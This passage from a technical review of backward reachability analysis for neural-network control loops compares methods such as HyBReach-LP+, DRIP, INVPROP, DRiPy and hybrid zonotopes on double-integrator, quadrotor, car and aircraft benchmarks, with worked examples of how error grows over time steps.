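Getting below the floor requires smaller later boxes, and one way to get them is to split the target. Each piece of the target gets its own chain of boxes going backward, and the final set is the union of the chains. A smaller target has a smaller backprojection set, so the network's bounds cover a smaller region at every step, including the steps between the current one and the target.

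Splitting the target alone works badly because the control limits make the backreachable box large even when the target is tiny, so the first relaxation at each step is still loose. In the example above, the control alone accounts for 2 of the box's 2.5 units of width in velocity. Rober and colleagues' HyBReach-LP+ algorithm splits the target once, at the start, and splits the backreachable set at each step of each chain.

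The experiment used the double integrator over five steps and averaged the final error over five targets placed at random along the positive position axis. Splitting only the target gave the worst results for a given computation time, and splitting only the backreachable set did better until its error stopped falling. Splitting both reduced the error by nearly an order of magnitude compared with either alone, for the same computation time.

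Two configurations had the same budget of 2,880 LPs over the five steps but different errors. One left the target whole and split the backreachable set into 144 guided cells, and its error stayed at the floor. The other split the target into a 4 × 4 grid and the backreachable set for each of the 16 pieces into nine cells, also 144 in total, and its error fell close to zero. Intermediate settings also fit the explanation. With a 2 × 2 split of the target, adding backreachable cells cut the error sharply until it reached a new, lower floor.

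All of these tests are in two dimensions. As with forward partitioning, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and each piece needs its own backward analysis. Guided splitting of the target might reduce that number, but the tests used a uniform grid.

### Using the target to tighten the network's bounds

Another approach is to relax the network more than once at the same step. Suppose a ReLU has an input z between −1 and 1, and the loop reaches the target only if the output y is at least 0.5. The relaxed ReLU satisfies y ≤ (z + 1)/2, so z must be at least 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, y equals z, so a second relaxation gives the exact bound, z ≥ 0.5.

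*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) applies this idea to the state. It computes a backprojection set, relaxes the loop again over that smaller set, and repeats. Each round can only shrink the set, and every intermediate result is a valid over-approximation. With boxes and LPs like those in BReach-LP, five rounds on the double integrator tightened the sets substantially, but further rounds brought no improvement. Akinwande and colleagues, who have extended this refinement to nonlinear loops, report that most backward methods handle only linear physics as of 2026.

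Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, use the target to tighten the bounds on individual neurons inside the network. Standard tools derive these bounds from the input region alone, and when that region is the whole domain of possible states, the bounds say almost nothing. Their algorithm, INVPROP, writes the target as a set of linear constraints, H f(x) + d ≤ 0, and bounds a quantity such as the lowest position by minimising

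c·x + γ·(H f(x) + d), with γ ≥ 0,

over the domain. For any state that leads into the target, the added term is zero or negative. The minimum of the sum is therefore never higher than the lowest value of c·x among those states, and any choice of γ gives a valid bound. The algorithm searches for the γ that gives the best one. Because a tighter bound in one layer can tighten the bounds in the layers before and after it, it goes through the network repeatedly.

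Their test on the double integrator, with the obstacle from the worked example above, shows how much backward error can grow over a longer horizon of ten steps. ReBReach-LP's set had about 4,021 times the volume of the true set and took 43 seconds to compute. INVPROP's set had 1.46 times the volume and took 18 seconds. Most of the gap comes from INVPROP's repeated tightening, which reduced the volume by about four orders of magnitude between the first round and the last.

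The figure of 4,021 is not directly comparable with the error of 2.97 above, because it measures the excess against the true set rather than the smallest box around it, and because INVPROP can use sloping edges that fit the set more closely. INVPROP is also designed to run on a graphics processor, so the times may partly reflect the hardware. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of a thousand, which suggests that linking the steps slows the growth of the error without stopping it.

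### Nonlinear loops

For nonlinear physics, the standard algorithm in the journal paper by Rober and colleagues draws a box at every step, and errors from the boxes and from the bounds on the physics compound. A second version, which makes a symbolic calculation after every third concrete step, gave visibly tighter sets on a ground robot. Both versions produced looser sets further back in time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular. The paper plots these results without error values, so they show that the sets loosen but not by how much.

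### When the growth stops

A backward analysis can sometimes finish before the end of the horizon, and then the error has no further steps in which to grow.

This happens most simply when a set is empty. If the LPs have no solution, no state leads to the target in one step. No state can then lead to it in two or more steps either, because its path would have to pass through the empty set. Rober and colleagues point out that this is the ideal outcome for a controller that always avoids its obstacle.

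In practice the set may not be empty even if the controller is good. A robot in the middle of a wide obstacle may need several steps to leave it, so the obstacle contains states that lead back into the obstacle. The analysis can still stop if the computed set one step before the target lies entirely inside the target, T:

- Every state in P(−2) moves into P(−1), which lies inside T. It therefore reaches T in one step, so it belongs to P(−1) as well.
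- The same argument puts P(−3) inside P(−2), and so on for every earlier set.

All the backprojection sets then lie inside the obstacle, so a single backward step is enough to prove that, over any horizon, the loop can hit the obstacle only if it starts there.

Rober and colleagues prove a more general version. If a set lies inside one computed before it, all the sets further back stay within the union of the sets between the two. The calculation must have started afresh from that earlier set, as it does from the original target. If the LPs instead link several steps, the next box contains only the states that go on to reach the obstacle, not all the states that lead into the earlier box, so the argument would have a gap.

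A forward analysis that propagates boxes can similarly stop if a new box lies inside an earlier one. But the backward rule is useful for obstacle avoidance because a controller that steers away from an obstacle tends to make the backward sets small. In their quadrotor test, Rober and colleagues computed six backward steps, but the last five were unnecessary because the first set already lay inside the obstacle.

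The rule doesn't help with the linear example, where the loop draws states towards the target and the true set grows at every step. Over-approximation alone can also make it fail. If the true set lies inside the obstacle but the computed one sticks out, the analysis must continue, and the excess becomes part of the next target. For a ground robot, Everett and colleagues split the obstacle into four cells, then used 15 rounds of refinement to bring the first computed set inside the obstacle. That single step was enough to prove that the robot could never hit the obstacle from any starting state outside it.

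## How much do backward sets depend on assumed control and state limits?

A backward analysis must bound the network before the backward set is known, so it first bounds the network over a region set by assumed limits on the control, the state, or both. Generous limits make this region large and the network's bounds loose, but limits that are too narrow can make the proof wrong.

### How the control limit widens the region

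In the earlier worked example, the double integrator had controls between −1 and 1 and an obstacle with half-widths of 0.25 in both position and velocity. The obstacle's one-step backreachable box has half-widths of 1.0 in position and 1.25 in velocity, regardless of the network.

If the analysis carried on without ever using the network, the half-widths k steps back would be

0.25 + 0.25k + Uk²/2 for position and 0.25 + Uk for velocity,

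where U is the control limit.

| Steps back | Half-widths with a limit of 1 | Half-widths with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.25) | (1.5, 2.25) |
| 2 | (2.75, 2.25) | (4.75, 4.25) |
| 3 | (5.5, 3.25) | (10.0, 6.25) |
| 4 | (9.25, 4.25) | (17.25, 8.25) |
| 5 | (14.0, 5.25) | (26.5, 10.25) |

With a control limit of 1, the box after five steps has an area of 294, compared with 0.25 for the obstacle. A mass that starts 14 units from the obstacle's centre, approaches at a speed of 5.25 and brakes as hard as it can throughout still ends up in the obstacle, so the exact set is as wide as the box. The growth here comes entirely from allowing any control within the limit at every step, not from the wrapping effect.

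The table gives the result when the network's bounds are too loose to exclude anything. A real analysis does better because it uses the network at each step and starts the next step from a smaller box.

Doubling the control limit also makes the bounds more likely to be loose. One step back, it raises the area of the box from 5 to 13.5. For a ReLU whose input is the sum of the position and velocity, both measured from the centre of the box, the input range grows from ±2.25 to ±3.75, and the largest gap between the ReLU and its linear upper bound grows from about 1.13 to 1.88. This happens even if the network's output always stays between -1 and 1, in which case the loop itself has not changed.

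The effect multiplies with the number of state variables. Rober and colleagues tested a quadrotor model made of three double integrators, one for each axis. Its network learned from a control law that commands accelerations of up to 4 near the obstacle. The obstacle has half-widths of 1 in every variable. With an acceleration limit of 4, one backward step gives a set with half-widths of 4 in each position and 5 in each velocity. This set has 20 times the obstacle's area in the position-velocity plane for each axis, and 8,000 times its volume in all six dimensions.

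### Limits that are too narrow

A small control limit is valid only if the network's control stays within it. For example, an obstacle might cover positions from 4.5 to 5. If a mass at position 5.5 has a velocity of −1.5 and receives a control of 1.5 from the network, one step later it is at position 4.75 with velocity zero, in the middle of the obstacle. An analysis that assumes a limit of 1 excludes the mass's initial state because its box stops at a velocity of −1.25, so it could certify a starting region from which the mass can hit the obstacle.

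Training doesn't guarantee that the network stays within the limit either. The double-integrator network learned to imitate a controller that stayed between −1 and 1, but its own output could still go outside that range. If the actuator clips excessive commands, the analysis should include the clipping in its model of the loop. This takes only two more ReLUs, since ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1 equals u between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range.

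Another option is to bound the network's output over the whole operating region and use that bound as the control limit. This is sound but often useless. The linear controller from the earlier examples sets the control to −0.4 times the position minus the velocity, so a region with positions up to 10 and velocities up to 5 gives a limit of 9. The backreachable box would then allow velocities up to 9.25, although the region only includes velocities up to 5. Akinwande and colleagues say that tight control bounds are often difficult to obtain in practice.

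### Limits on the state

The early version of BReach-LP assumed only control limits. In their journal paper, Rober and colleagues added a set of allowed states, because a target set contains no information about which earlier states are practical. In their example, a vehicle moving at very high speed can reach the obstacle from far away, so allowing such speeds widens the position range of the backward set, even if the engineer knows that the vehicle could never go that fast within the horizon.

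Suppose the mass in the double integrator never moves faster than 2, and the control limit is still 1. The velocity range stops growing at the second step back, and from then on the position range grows by 2 per step instead of by a larger amount each step. After five steps, the half-widths are (8.625, 2) instead of (14.0, 5.25), and the area is 69 instead of 294.

The calculation can include a speed limit in two ways. One is to add a constraint that discards every earlier state above the limit. The other is to clip the speed in the physics model, so that a vehicle at top speed stays there when commanded to accelerate. For linear loops, Rober and colleagues use only the constraint, because clipping would make the physics nonlinear, with kinks that a linear program can't represent exactly. They clip for nonlinear loops, where their method already solves mixed-integer programs that can represent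 the kinks exactly.

A linear model that leaves out a vehicle's physical speed limit can miss states that lead to the unsafe set. Suppose the top speed is 2 and the unsafe set includes that speed. A real vehicle moving at 2 that receives a control of 1 stays at 2 and may enter the unsafe set. In the unclipped linear model, its speed rises to 3, which is outside the unsafe set, so the analysis drops the state. In a linear analysis, state limits are therefore safe to use only to state that the loop never leaves the region, not to replace a physical cut-off.

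The entire trajectory also has to stay inside the region. If the loop can leave the region and return before hitting the obstacle, the linked constraints exclude that path, so the proof does not cover it.

### Domain refinement

Partitioning reduces the damage from a large region by cutting it up, whereas DRIP shrinks the region by relaxing the loop again over each new set. In the full version by Everett and colleagues, one backward step goes like this:

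1. Use the control limits to compute a box around the backreachable set, as BReach-LP does. This is the first region.
2. Describe the target by its faces, each of the form a·x ≤ b. For each face, use CROWN to find a linear function m·x + n that is never larger than a·f(x) anywhere in the region. Here CROWN relaxes the whole loop at once, physics included, and not only the network.
3. A state that leads into the target must satisfy a·f(x) ≤ b, so it must also satisfy m·x + n ≤ b. Add these inequalities to the ones that already describe the region.
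4. The result is a smaller region that still contains every state leading into the target. Go back to the second step and relax the loop over it.

Repeating the relaxation is sound because it only has to hold for states that lead into the target, and the region always contains all of them.

A simple model shows what the repetition does to the assumed limits. Take the linear controller again, with a target square of half-width 0.1 around the origin. It needs no relaxation, so pretend that relaxing it over a box with half-widths h₁ and h₂ leaves the control uncertain by 0.05 × (h₁ + h₂) either way. If we draw a box after each round, the half-widths are:

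| Round | Starting from a control limit of 1 | Starting from a control limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (backreachable box) | (0.70, 1.10) | (1.20, 2.10) |
| 1 | (0.48, 1.05) | (0.66, 1.43) |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.98) | (0.51, 1.12) |
| 3 | (0.43, 0.96) | (0.45, 1.01) |
| After many rounds | (0.42, 0.94) | (0.42, 0.94) |

Both columns end with the same half-widths, so the looser limit no longer affects the result, though it takes a few more rounds. These half-widths are still larger than the exact values of (0.25, 0.60), because the boxes stop shrinking when the slack at their current size is just enough to reproduce them.

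Refinement makes progress only when the bounds are reasonably tight. If the slack in this model is 0.1 per unit instead of 0.05, the box from the limit of 1 doesn't shrink at all, and the box from the limit of 2 shrinks only in position, from 1.20 to 1.03. The assumed limit then determines the result, and the analyst has to split the region or the target before refining. That may be why Everett and colleagues still split the obstacle into four cells for their ground robot, although they don't discuss it.

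### Polytopes instead of boxes

DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes, which are regions with flat faces at any angle. The inequalities from the third step describe a polytope directly. In the linear example, the exact backprojection set is a parallelogram with an area of 0.2, while the smallest box around it has an area of 0.6. With the slack that remains after many rounds, the inequalities enclose an area of about 0.45, and the box around that region has an area of about 1.58. Any excess area becomes part of the next target, so using polytopes also reduces the excess at every earlier step.

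This also gives a way to choose the angles of the faces. DRIP computes them by working back from the target's faces through the relaxed loop, whereas a designer who fixes them in advance may choose badly.

Polytopes are harder to use as the region for the relaxation, because CROWN normally works over a box. Everett and colleagues solve this by writing each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. A linear layer in front of the loop turns the weights into a state. The relaxation then runs over all possible weights, and the minimum of a linear function over them is its smallest coefficient.

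They tested the parts separately on five steps of the double integrator with the ten-neuron network:

- Refinement with boxes and linear programs stopped helping after five rounds, much as in the model above.
- With polytopes for the sets but boxes for the relaxation, five rounds gave nearly perfect bounds on the first three sets. The two furthest from the obstacle were still somewhat loose.
- With polytopes for both, those two sets became much tighter as well.

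The full method had 371 times less error in the final set than BReach-LP, took a similar time of about 0.3 seconds and needed no partitioning. The polytopes made the sets smaller and also reduced computation time, because closed-form inequalities replaced many of the linear programs.

The factor of 371 somewhat overstates DRIP's improvement over the earlier algorithms, because it compares DRIP with BReach-LP, the loosest of them. Rober and colleagues found that ReBReach-LP had about an eighth of BReach-LP's error. Compared with ReBReach-LP, DRIP's gain would be a factor of roughly 45, although the two papers measure error slightly differently. The DRIP paper divides the excess by the area of the true set, and Rober and colleagues divide it by the area of the box around that set.

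Polytopes also get more complicated with every step. For a loop with n state variables, the first region has 2n faces, and each round can add as many faces as the target has. With two variables and five rounds per step, the first backward set can have up to 24 faces, the second 124 and the fifth 15,624. Converting faces into corners can be an even bigger problem in high dimensions. The DRIP-HPoly variant skips the conversion by relaxing over a box around the polytope, as in the second test above. Everett and colleagues also suggest replacing the polytope with a simpler outer shape after each step, but they found no need for this on their two systems, which have only two state variables each.

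DRIP still uses control bounds known in advance in the first step above, so Akinwande and colleagues slightly overstate the method when they describe it as removing the need for them. It does make the result much less sensitive to those bounds, to a degree that depends on whether the first few rounds can shrink the region.

### DRiPy: refinement for nonlinear loops

CROWN's linear bounds suit linear physics. For nonlinear physics, Akinwande and colleagues built a version of the same loop that really does without control limits. Their algorithm, DRiPy, begins with the whole operating domain, a box that the analyst expects the system never to leave:

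1. Encode the ReLU network as a mixed-integer program over the domain.
2. Build polyhedral enclosures of the physics over the domain, as OvertPoly does in the forward direction.
3. For each state variable, solve one program for its lowest value and one for its highest value among the states that lead into the target. These give a new box.
4. Use the new box as the domain and repeat, until a round improves the volume by less than 1% or after ten rounds.

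Shrinking the domain tightens the bounds on the dynamics. It may also make the optimization problems easier to solve, because fewer neurons can be either on or off over a smaller box. For several steps, the algorithm can link copies of the loop in one symbolic calculation. Alternatively, it can first compute a box for each step in turn, then use those boxes to limit the domain of the symbolic calculation.

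The comparison method was the nonlinear algorithm by Rober and colleagues, called BReach-MILP in their paper and HyBReach-MILP in the 2026 comparison. It needs the state limits to compute its first bounds on the physics, and the control limits to compute the backreachable box over which it recomputes those bounds. This shrinks the region only once, to a size that depends on how tight the control limits are.

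Akinwande and colleagues ran five symbolic steps backward from the unsafe set on three benchmarks, with three sizes of network for each. These are the results for the smallest networks:

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA cart (4 states) | 1.1 s, 0.144 | 1.6 s, 0.167 | 5.2 s, 0.042 |
| Unicycle car (4 states) | 5,501 s, 1,840 | 61 s, 151 | 1,898 s, 40 |
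| Attitude control (6 states) | 1,872 s, 373,000 | 78 s, 25,700 | 1,166 s, 125 |

The second number in each cell is the volume of the computed set. On the cart, HyBReach-MILP was the fastest and gave a slightly tighter set than unrefined DRiPy, because it represents the nonlinear physics more precisely. On the car and the aircraft, unrefined DRiPy was much faster than HyBReach-MILP, and its sets had less than a tenth the volume. Refinement cut the volume by a further factor of nearly 4 on the car and about 200 on the aircraft, and DRiPy with refinement still finished sooner than HyBReach-MILP.

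For the car, refinement took 1,898 seconds with the small network and 1,611 with the large one, but only 125 with the medium one, where the boxes settled after fewer rounds.

The gain is much larger on the aircraft, probably because its equations are more nonlinear than the cart's. The rate at which the aircraft's orientation changes includes terms such as a rotation rate times the sum of the squared orientation variables. The operating domain lets each orientation variable run from −7 to 7 and each rotation rate from −3 to 3, so in one corner an orientation variable would change by about 66 in a single 0.1-second step. Near the unsafe set, where all these values are below 1, the same terms are tiny. Bounds that have to cover the corner are therefore very loose near the unsafe set, and each round of refinement removes more of the corners. The cart's equations are nearly linear, so a smaller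 domain helps them less.

### How much of the gain is real

The volumes exaggerate HyBReach-MILP's weakness. Akinwande and colleagues limited each solver call to 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time on the harder benchmarks. A mixed-integer solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, but a looser one, so the timeouts inflated HyBReach-MILP's volumes as well as its running times. For the aircraft, they also had to use a coarser setting for its bounds on the physics, because it timed out at the normal one. Its control limits came from a parameter search, and the paper doesn't list the values or test how much they mattered. Someone who knew the actuators better might have got tighter sets from the same algorithm.

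A bound based only on the speed limit suggests how loose the sets for the car were. Five steps cover one second, and the unsafe set is a square with a half-width of 0.2 in position, at any heading. If the car can't go faster than 2, it has to start within 2 units of that square in each direction to reach it. A box with that range of positions, every heading and every speed up to 2 has a volume of about 490. HyBReach-MILP's set is almost four times as large, so it is less useful to an engineer than the speed limit alone. DRiPy's refined set, with a volume of 40, is much smaller than the box.

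The aircraft's operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's set therefore covers 63% of the domain, unrefined DRiPy's about 4% and refined DRiPy's about 0.02%. The paper gives no true volumes, so readers can't tell from it how much of refined DRiPy's volume of 125 is still excess.

All three aircraft controllers gave the same box volumes to three digits (373,000, 25,700 and 125), although the largest network has four times as many neurons per layer as the smallest. The networks learned from the same kind of expert, so they may behave alike. The domain and the bounds on the physics may also determine the size of these boxes more than the controller does.

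DRiPy removes the control limits but relies more heavily on the state limits, because the operating domain is now all that keeps the first round finite. Refinement can shrink a domain that is too large but can't correct one that is too small. The unicycle benchmark may have this problem. As printed in the paper's appendix, its domain allows speeds between −1 and 1, but the car starts at about 1.5 and the unsafe set includes speeds up to 2. This may be a misprint. If the runs did use that domain, the backward sets would exclude the car's starting states, and the avoidance test would pass whatever the controller did.

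## Do more exact set shapes stop the growth?

In the linear example, boxes made the computed set more than 200 times too large after five steps in either direction, even though there was no network to relax. The direction seems to matter less than the shape used to store the set. One can check this by storing every set in a shape that fits it exactly and seeing what error remains, as Xiangru Xu and his co-authors at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have done in both directions. For linear physics and a ReLU network, no error remains, but the description of the set gets longer with every step.

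### Storing a set without error

A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called generators, where each weight ranges from −1 to 1. The starting square in the linear example has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To move a zonotope through a linear step, we multiply the centre and the generators by the matrix, which adds no error. One step turns the two generators into (0.8, −0.4) and (0.5, 0), which span exactly the parallelogram that the box had to enclose. After five steps there are still two generators, and the wrapping effect never appears.

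A ReLU bends the set, so one zonotope no longer fits it. Bird and colleagues introduced a shape that can bend in *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021). A hybrid zonotope contains every state

x = c + Gξ + Hs, where Aξ + Es = d.

Each entry of ξ is a continuous weight between −1 and 1, and each entry of s is either −1 or 1. Each choice of s gives one convex piece with flat faces, or no piece if the equations have no solution for that choice, so 20 binary variables can describe a union of up to about a million pieces.

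The graph of a single ReLU, y = max(0, z), needs two pieces. For inputs between −1 and 1, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, write it with four continuous variables and one binary variable:

z = 0.5 − 0.5ξ₁ − 0.5ξ₂ − 0.5s and y = 0.5 − 0.5ξ₂,

where ξ₁ + ξ₃ + s = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − s = 1.

If s = 1, the last equation forces ξ₂ to be 1, so y is zero and z runs from −1 to 0. If s = −1, the other equation forces ξ₁ to be 1, so y equals z and both run from 0 to 1. If s could also take values between −1 and 1, the set would become the triangle of the usual relaxation, which includes points such as z = 0, y = 0.5.

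### One backward step

For a linear loop, the backward step goes like this:

1. Describe a region of allowed states, such as a large box.
2. Add the five variables and two equations above for each neuron, plus one equation that sets the neuron's input to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The result describes the network's graph, meaning every pair of a state x in the region and its control π(x).
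3. Add the variables and equations that describe the target, and require Ax + Bπ(x) to equal a point in the target.
4. Keep only the x part of each pair.

The states that satisfy all the equations are exactly the states in the region that lead into the target. They form another hybrid zonotope, which becomes the next target.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the double integrator with a network that had ten neurons in one hidden layer and five in the other. Two more ReLUs clip the control to between −1 and 1, for a total of 17. Each step then adds the following:

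| Part | Continuous variables | Binary variables | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State region (a box) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 ReLUs | 68 | 17 | 51 |
| Link to the target | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total per step | 70 | 17 | 53 |

After five steps, the set has 352 continuous variables (including two for the obstacle itself), 85 binary variables and 265 equations. This matches the reported size.

Zhang and colleagues used a state region from −40 to 40 in both position and velocity. Linear bounds on the network would be very loose over a region that large, but an exact encoding stays exact over any region, so enlarging it only adds solving time. A region that is too small can still make the proof wrong. The ReLU formula also needs a range that contains every possible input to the neuron, for which they used −400 to 400.

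### What the backward tests found

The obstacle was the one from the earlier worked example. The mass started between −1.25 and 0.25 with a velocity between 0.4 and 0.6. Over five steps, the exact sets proved that the mass would miss the obstacle. BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP both raised a false alarm because their boxes touched the initial set.

Zhang and colleagues report that computing the exact sets took 0.045 seconds, compared with 1.23 seconds for BReach-LP and 11.7 for ReBReach-LP. This comparison favors the exact method because the 0.045 seconds covers only assembling matrices. Checking whether the sets intersect the initial set requires solving one mixed-integer program per step, which took another 0.639 seconds. The total of about 0.68 seconds is still the lowest of the three, although the implementations used different languages. The test also left out stronger methods, such as guided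 partitioning and DRIP.

The second test was a ground robot with four state variables, modelled as two double integrators. Its five-step set had 404 continuous variables, 95 binary variables and 305 equations, and the solver took 0.745 seconds. Doubling the number of state variables hardly changed the computation needed, since the method doesn't divide the state space into cells. Each extra state variable adds one continuous variable and one equation per step, and the neurons account for the other variables and equations.

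The set description grows in proportion to the horizon, but the solving time may not. The last program for the double integrator has 85 binary variables, which allow up to 2⁸⁵ (about 4 × 10²⁵) combinations. The solver evidently ruled out nearly all of them, but this is not guaranteed for mixed-integer programs. In effect, the hybrid zonotope represents the symbolic calculation as a set. At ten steps it would have 170 binary variables. Both tests stopped at five steps, so they show that the error vanishes but give little evidence of how long a horizon the method can handle.

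### The same shapes going forward

Forward analysis can use the same method. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, pass a set through the network one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input can have either sign, they split the set where the input is zero, set the negative values to zero, and join the two parts into one hybrid zonotope.

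Earlier exact methods kept the parts as a list. Some used star sets, which are like zonotopes but allow any linear inequalities on the weights. Others used constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations on the weights. For a ten-neuron controller, the list could in principle grow by a factor of up to 1,024 at every step, though a small set crosses few of the boundaries where neurons switch.

Exact forward sets also keep diverging trajectories separate. In the earlier example, where the forward position becomes |x|, the V stays two line segments, and an obstacle between its tips causes no false alarm. Keeping separate groups of states apart is just as important for backward sets. If the unsafe set in that example covers forward positions from 0.9 to 1, the vehicle reaches it from x between −1 and −0.9 or between 0.9 and 1. Any convex set that contains both groups also contains x = 0, which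 leads to a forward position of 0, outside the unsafe set.

Zhang and Xu tested two forward steps of the double integrator, starting from two separate squares with a gap of 0.1 between them. The error is the relative difference in size between the computed set and the exact one at the second step:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.146 | 0 |
| Lists of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
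| Reach-LP | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Reach-SDP | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

The exact method was faster than everything except plain Reach-LP. Starting from two squares probably helped it, because a convex method has to include the gap between them unless it treats the squares separately. Two steps is also a very short horizon, and this version of the method scales badly. Each cut copies the whole description, which doubles the number of binary variables and adds one more. A description that starts with no binary variables would have 1,023 after ten cuts, and the number of continuous variables can grow even faster.

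That explosion came from the encoding, not the forward direction. The 2023 backward method describes the network's graph instead of cutting the set, so it needs only one binary variable per neuron. The same graph also works for forward reachability, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024), from the same group, uses one framework for both directions.

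### Nonlinear physics

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot follow a curve exactly. For nonlinear dynamics, the group therefore encloses the graph of each curved function in a chain of flat-sided pieces, which makes the sets over-approximations again.

In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (American Control Conference, 2024), Zhang, Zhang and Xu compared two ways to enclose the cubic term of a Duffing oscillator, a spring-like system whose only nonlinear term is the cube of the position. Both methods used ten breakpoints, and so nine pieces, and by their formulas both need nine binary variables. OVERT, which fits its upper and lower bounds piece by piece, uses 36 continuous variables. It gave visibly tighter backward sets than the other method, which adds the same margin of error everywhere and uses 22.

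Bounding the cube over the whole state region made the sets loose. The remedy, similar to the refinement described earlier, was to bound the cube again over boxes drawn around the computed sets. The error over five steps levelled off after one round. The set's size grew linearly up to eight steps, and refinement didn't add to it, although each extra round added about the same amount of time. The paper compares the results only with samples of the true sets, arguing that no existing set-propagation method could handle the system, but the mixed-integer algorithm by Rober and colleagues, which it cites, would have been a natural comparison.

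A network with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, brings in the same kind of error, since its curves also need enclosing. The results so far divide like this:

| Loop | Computed sets |
|---|---|
| Linear physics, ReLU network | Exact in both directions |
| Recurrent ReLU networks for both the physics and the controller | Exact in both directions for the network model of the physics |
| Nonlinear physics, ReLU network | Over-approximate, because of the physics |
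| Linear physics, tanh or sigmoid network | Over-approximate, because of the network |

Work since 2025 has not solved the problem for nonlinear loops. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) claims exact sets for a class of nonlinear systems by allowing polynomial terms. Description size is likely to be a problem there too, since cubing a cubic gives a polynomial of degree nine. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) computes under-approximations for nonlinear physics, for reaching goals rather than avoiding obstacles. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly, and bounds the set with a box instead.

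### Making the description smaller

Exact sets avoid numerical error, but their descriptions grow longer and the solver's problem gets harder in both forward and backward reachability. *pyspect* (2025), a hybrid-zonotope toolbox, also lists this growth as a drawback because it carries over into every later calculation. Most methods for shortening the description bring back some error.

Removing redundant binary variables simplifies the description of the set without changing the set itself. If only 1,000 of the 2⁸⁵ combinations of binary values gave a non-empty piece, ten binary variables could be enough to tell them apart. But the method in *Hybrid zonotopes* first needs a list of the possible combinations, and its running time grows with the square of their number. It also leaves the number of pieces unchanged.

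One way to reduce computation is to let the binary variables take any value between −1 and 1. Zhang and Xu prove that, for the sets their 2022 method builds, relaxing every binary variable gives the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the original. In their test on one step of a four-state model of sideways vehicle motion, the error was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for an older convex approximation. Over that single step, the relaxed version took slightly longer than the exact one (0.079 seconds against 0.062). The convex hull also fills in the V, so the false alarm between its tips returns.

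The 2023 letter claims that relaxing its backward sets also gives the tightest convex set. This claim is probably too strong, because the 2022 proof depends on joining pieces one pair at a time, and the later encoding doesn't do this. Its relaxation replaces each ReLU separately with a triangle, which can leave a set larger than the convex hull.

Reducing the number of continuous variables also makes the set less accurate. Merging generators that point the same way is harmless, but further reduction removes a variable together with an equation, and the requirement that the variable stay between −1 and 1 is lost. *RAZeR* (2026) addresses the same problem in plain zonotopes, where stronger reduction also tends to give looser sets. It picks a reduction method for each generator using an easily computed estimate of the effect on later steps.

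Another approach is to limit the number of binary variables. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* ranks all the unstable neurons, across every layer and time step, by the area of their relaxation triangle. The neurons with the largest triangles keep their binary variables, and the rest are relaxed to their triangles. Raising the limit never enlarges the set, and the set is exact once every unstable neuron has a binary variable.

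The example was two carts joined by springs, with one small recurrent network representing the physics and another the controller. By the fifth time step, only nine of at least 48 neuron evaluations were unstable, so nine binary variables were enough to give the exact forward set. Allowing only two binary variables gave a visibly larger set.

The direction of the analysis still matters because it affects the number of unstable neurons. A forward analysis encodes the network over the initial set, which is usually small, so few neurons can switch, whereas a backward analysis needs a larger region. The group therefore generally prefers forward analysis for safety checks and uses backward sets to find the unsafe starting states when a check fails. In the 2023 double-integrator test, the initial set had an area of 0.3 and the state region an area of 6,400. All 17 ReLUs received a binary variable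 at every step, and a smaller region would probably have made some of these variables unnecessary. Since the controller clips its output to between −1 and 1, the box around the backreachable set, with an area of 5, would have been a valid region for the first step back.

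## Is one direction more accurate in principle?

If forward and backward analysis use the same approximate model of the loop and compute their sets exactly under that model, their tests either both pass or both fail. In practice, each analysis relaxes the network over its own region and so builds its own model, which can give one direction an advantage.

### Why the two tests must agree

Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) such that an approximate model allows the loop to move from x to y in one step. To be sound, R must contain every real step (x, f(x)). It also contains steps that the loop never takes, because the bounds on the network or the physics are loose. A chain is a sequence of states in which every step is in R.

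Suppose that both analyses compute their sets exactly under R, without boxes or any other simplification. The proof then goes like this:

1. The forward set at step t contains exactly the states at the end of a t-step chain that begins in the initial set. At t = 0 this is the initial set itself, and each further step extends the chains by one allowed step.
2. By the same reasoning in reverse, the backward set t steps before the target contains exactly the states at the start of a t-step chain that ends in the unsafe set.
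3. If the forward set touches the unsafe set, some t-step chain runs from the initial set to the unsafe set. The first state of that chain lies in both the initial set and the backward set, so the backward test fails too.
4. If the backward set touches the initial set, such a chain also exists, and its last state makes the forward test fail.

The loop doesn't have to be linear or invertible, and the sets don't have to be convex. The model can change from one step to the next, as long as both analyses use the same model at each step.

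Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proved the corresponding result for continuous-time systems and for hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. He asks whether a system is safe for every value its input can take within some limits. Slack in a network's bounds plays the same role as that input, since the proof must hold for every control the bounds permit.

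### An example with one state variable

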